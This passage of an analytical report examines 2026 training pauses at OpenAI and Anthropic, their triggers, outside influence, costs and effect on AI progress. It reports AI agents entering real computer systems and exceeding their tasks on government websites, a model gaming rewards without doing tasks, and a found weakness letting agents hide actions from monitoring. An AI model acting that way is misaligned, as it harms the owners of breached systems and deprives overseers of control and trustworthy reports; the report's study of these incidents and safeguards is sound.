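OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems because an outside company's test environment had an internet connection it should not have had. Anthropic reported these on 30 July. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, from its own testing of Mythos 5.

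### What stopped, and for how long

The table comes mainly from the companies' own statements, including OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). For September, the table uses a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The exception is the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, according to Reuters.

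| What stopped | Who decided | Stated trigger | Length | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | OpenAI | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks | Smaller runs, under stricter controls |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI | The breach, and signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Until 28 August | The run itself, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold |
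| Astra training and tests that fell short of new security rules | OpenAI | The possible Critical rating | From 7 August, with no single end date | Work that met the new rules, with safety research first in line |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Anthropic | Unauthorised actions by Claude models | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning by 31 August |
| Cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's unreleased models | Anthropic | The same | Brief for internal tests, unstated for external ones | Both kinds by 31 August |
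| Reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models | OpenAI | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Both, on 1 October |
| October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Shelved | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, on 17 November |

The companies made all these decisions themselves. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the Astra delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

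Neither lab stopped all its work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the pauses as substantial but nothing like what PauseAI has asked for. It adds that Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, had probably finished training well before then.

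Both labs had also halted work earlier in the year for their own reasons. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises, for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of them. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. Neither company credits an outsider with these decisions.

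### What outsiders contributed

Hugging Face probably contributed the most, because it announced the attack before OpenAI had identified its agents. OpenAI might have found the damage to its own infrastructure anyway, but it could have dealt with much of it privately. Once the breach was public, OpenAI had to explain its part, which led Anthropic to discover its own incidents.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, published reports on the breach on 26 August. By then the two-week pause was over, and OpenAI restarted its largest run two days later. The reports gave the public an account that OpenAI had not written, but they came too late to cause the pause.

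The two groups also tested OpenAI's internal safeguards in a pilot review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the groups found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published in October. Their work affected what OpenAI had to fix, but there is no evidence that it determined when training stopped.

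The press may have had more influence on the September pause. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* connects it to a series of reports about uncontrolled agents, including some that had gone beyond their tasks on American government websites. OpenAI blames a configuration error that gave a research model internet access. The company says the pause began on 20 September, several days before the news about the government websites. If so, that coverage did not cause the pause, though it may have made OpenAI more careful about ending it.

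Government inquiries are harder to connect to the pauses. In September, after the summer pauses had ended, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach. The Federal Trade Commission's wider inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, according to Axios, so the labs may have expected scrutiny. Neither lab has publicly cited an inquiry as a reason for pausing.

### Amodei's call and the replies

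In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slowdown because AI was starting to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face breach had shown how badly agents could behave. He wrote that "progress will still seem fast" even if the labs held back.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes more of the argument. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent the time on alignment. His plan had three steps:

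1. Frontier labs give embedded evaluators permanent access.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, while still restricting China's access to advanced chips.

Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would delay releases, which is not what Amodei had asked for. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan.

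Demis Hassabis, who by then was no longer Google DeepMind's chief executive, also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He said Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Because the second and third steps depend heavily on governments, these reactions left only the first, which a lab can take alone. Anthropic did not announce a delay to its next training run until Amodei's second essay in November.

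### Why did the labs stop?

Fear of what the models might do fits the details of the pauses best. OpenAI first stopped the work in which models could run code or reach the internet, and restarted it in stages as engineers strengthened the barriers. It tightened the rules for Astra on the day it found evidence of a possible Critical rating. Publicity seems less likely to have been the main motive, because OpenAI announced the two-week pause only after it was over and waited until 23 October to say that training had resumed on 1 October.

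Fear of lawsuits would have led to many of the same decisions, since the agents had entered other people's computers. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might have a legal claim. But fear of lawsuits does not easily explain why OpenAI held back its largest run until it had more evidence of the models' alignment. A company worried only about lawsuits could have cut the run off from the internet and continued.

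The employees' joint letter appeared on 28 July, eight days after OpenAI shut down part of its training system, so it did not start the summer pause. It may have lengthened the pause or tightened the conditions for restarting. The alarm after Coxon's resignation came later still. It could help explain why OpenAI's September halt was broader and covered internal use of its best models, but a second escape within three months was also a good reason to stop more of the work.

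*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists less flattering suspicions that the labs wanted to shut out competitors, cut their spending before listing on the stock market, or save scarce compute. OpenAI's records count against the last two, because researchers quickly reassigned most of the chips Astra lost to other models. OpenAI also gained no obvious advantage by slowing down first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, but two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training environments.

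Commercial advantage is a better explanation for Amodei's essay than for the pauses. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that bound every lab could have protected its lead. This is a reason to let someone else set the limits, though it doesn't make Amodei insincere.

A planned stock market listing also gives a company a selfish reason to be careful, because another break-in could frighten investors. Either that concern or fear of the models themselves could have led executives to stop a training run. The public evidence is not enough to tell which motive was behind the pauses, but it does show that the labs acted mainly on what they had found in their own systems.

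### How much work was lost?

After the July shutdown, the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Most of the Astra-class work that continued until 6 August was done to test security and safety improvements. This pause passes the first of the four tests because less compute, an important input, went into making models more capable.

The restrictions of 7 August had much less effect. In the following week, the number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers told OpenAI that they had found other uses for chips they could no longer use for Astra, so some of the work was displaced within the company.

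OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. The company had more compute than before, and the count doesn't measure the experiments' importance, but it suggests that research had not come to a standstill. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had built using more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

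OpenAI's two halts to reinforcement learning lasted 25 days in total. If every frontier lab had stopped all work for that long, the best score on Epoch's index would have been about one point lower. The actual loss must be smaller, because only OpenAI stopped for those 25 days, and it continued with other research.

Each day of the September halt may have set research back more than a day of the July one, because staff also lost the use of their best models. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday by a person. Staff could presumably still use weaker models, so their research would have slowed but not stopped.

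OpenAI's new monitoring could delay the company by as much as the pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. If all training compute carried this extra cost, and effective compute grew 15-fold a year, the delay would be about 25 days. This is an upper limit because monitoring covers only some of the work, and the delay could shrink if engineers make the system cheaper.

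The monitoring system also gives staff some power to stop work. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They no longer have to persuade an executive before stopping a dangerous run, though this doesn't let them halt the company's whole training programme.

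This is far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. To delay the frontier by one year, every lab would have to stop all work for 25 days about 15 times.

### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It instead released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new top model, depending on the original date. OpenAI had restarted reinforcement learning on 1 October, which left nearly seven weeks for more training and tests before the launch.

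Other companies did not wait. By the time GPT-6.2 Astra appeared, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on a broad index by the research firm Artificial Analysis. These scores from that index come from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026):

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
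| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 57 |

OpenAI's delay therefore did not stop the best publicly available AI from improving after early September. The main effect was that OpenAI lost its lead, as the race models would predict for a lab that holds back alone.

The new model is also a mixed improvement. OpenAI reports that it scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Zvi Mowshowitz found it more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model is the first public one OpenAI has rated High for AI self-improvement, its category for models that can speed up AI research. A few weeks after its second pause, OpenAI was therefore selling a model that may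 help it and others build the next ones faster.

### Did the trend change?

Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 on its index, 4.5 points above the previous record, which Claude Fable 5 set 86 days earlier. The best score normally rises 14 to 16 points a year, or 3.3 to 3.8 points in 86 days. Progress was therefore slightly faster than usual during a summer with several pauses, but the difference is well within the index's margin of error. GPT-6 Astra is also a poor test of the pauses, because the large runs that OpenAI held back longest were for later versions.

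METR's updated time-horizon chart shows no slowdown either. METR's October study found that Anthropic had sped up, even though the study covers the weeks when the company had paused its higher-risk training environments. Progress might have been even faster without the pause, and charts of actual results can't rule that out.

Even a complete 25-day halt by every lab would have shortened the time horizon by only about 13%. METR could not reliably detect a difference that small in models this capable, and the partial pauses of 2026 must have had a smaller effect.

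In late November or early December, OpenAI proposed another measure to help people follow and pace AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that the company published the perplexity of its base models over time. A base model has finished pretraining but not the later stages of training, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. Publishing these figures regularly could reveal progress in models the public has not seen. But the pauses of 2026 mainly interrupted reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so the figures would not have shown most of their effect.
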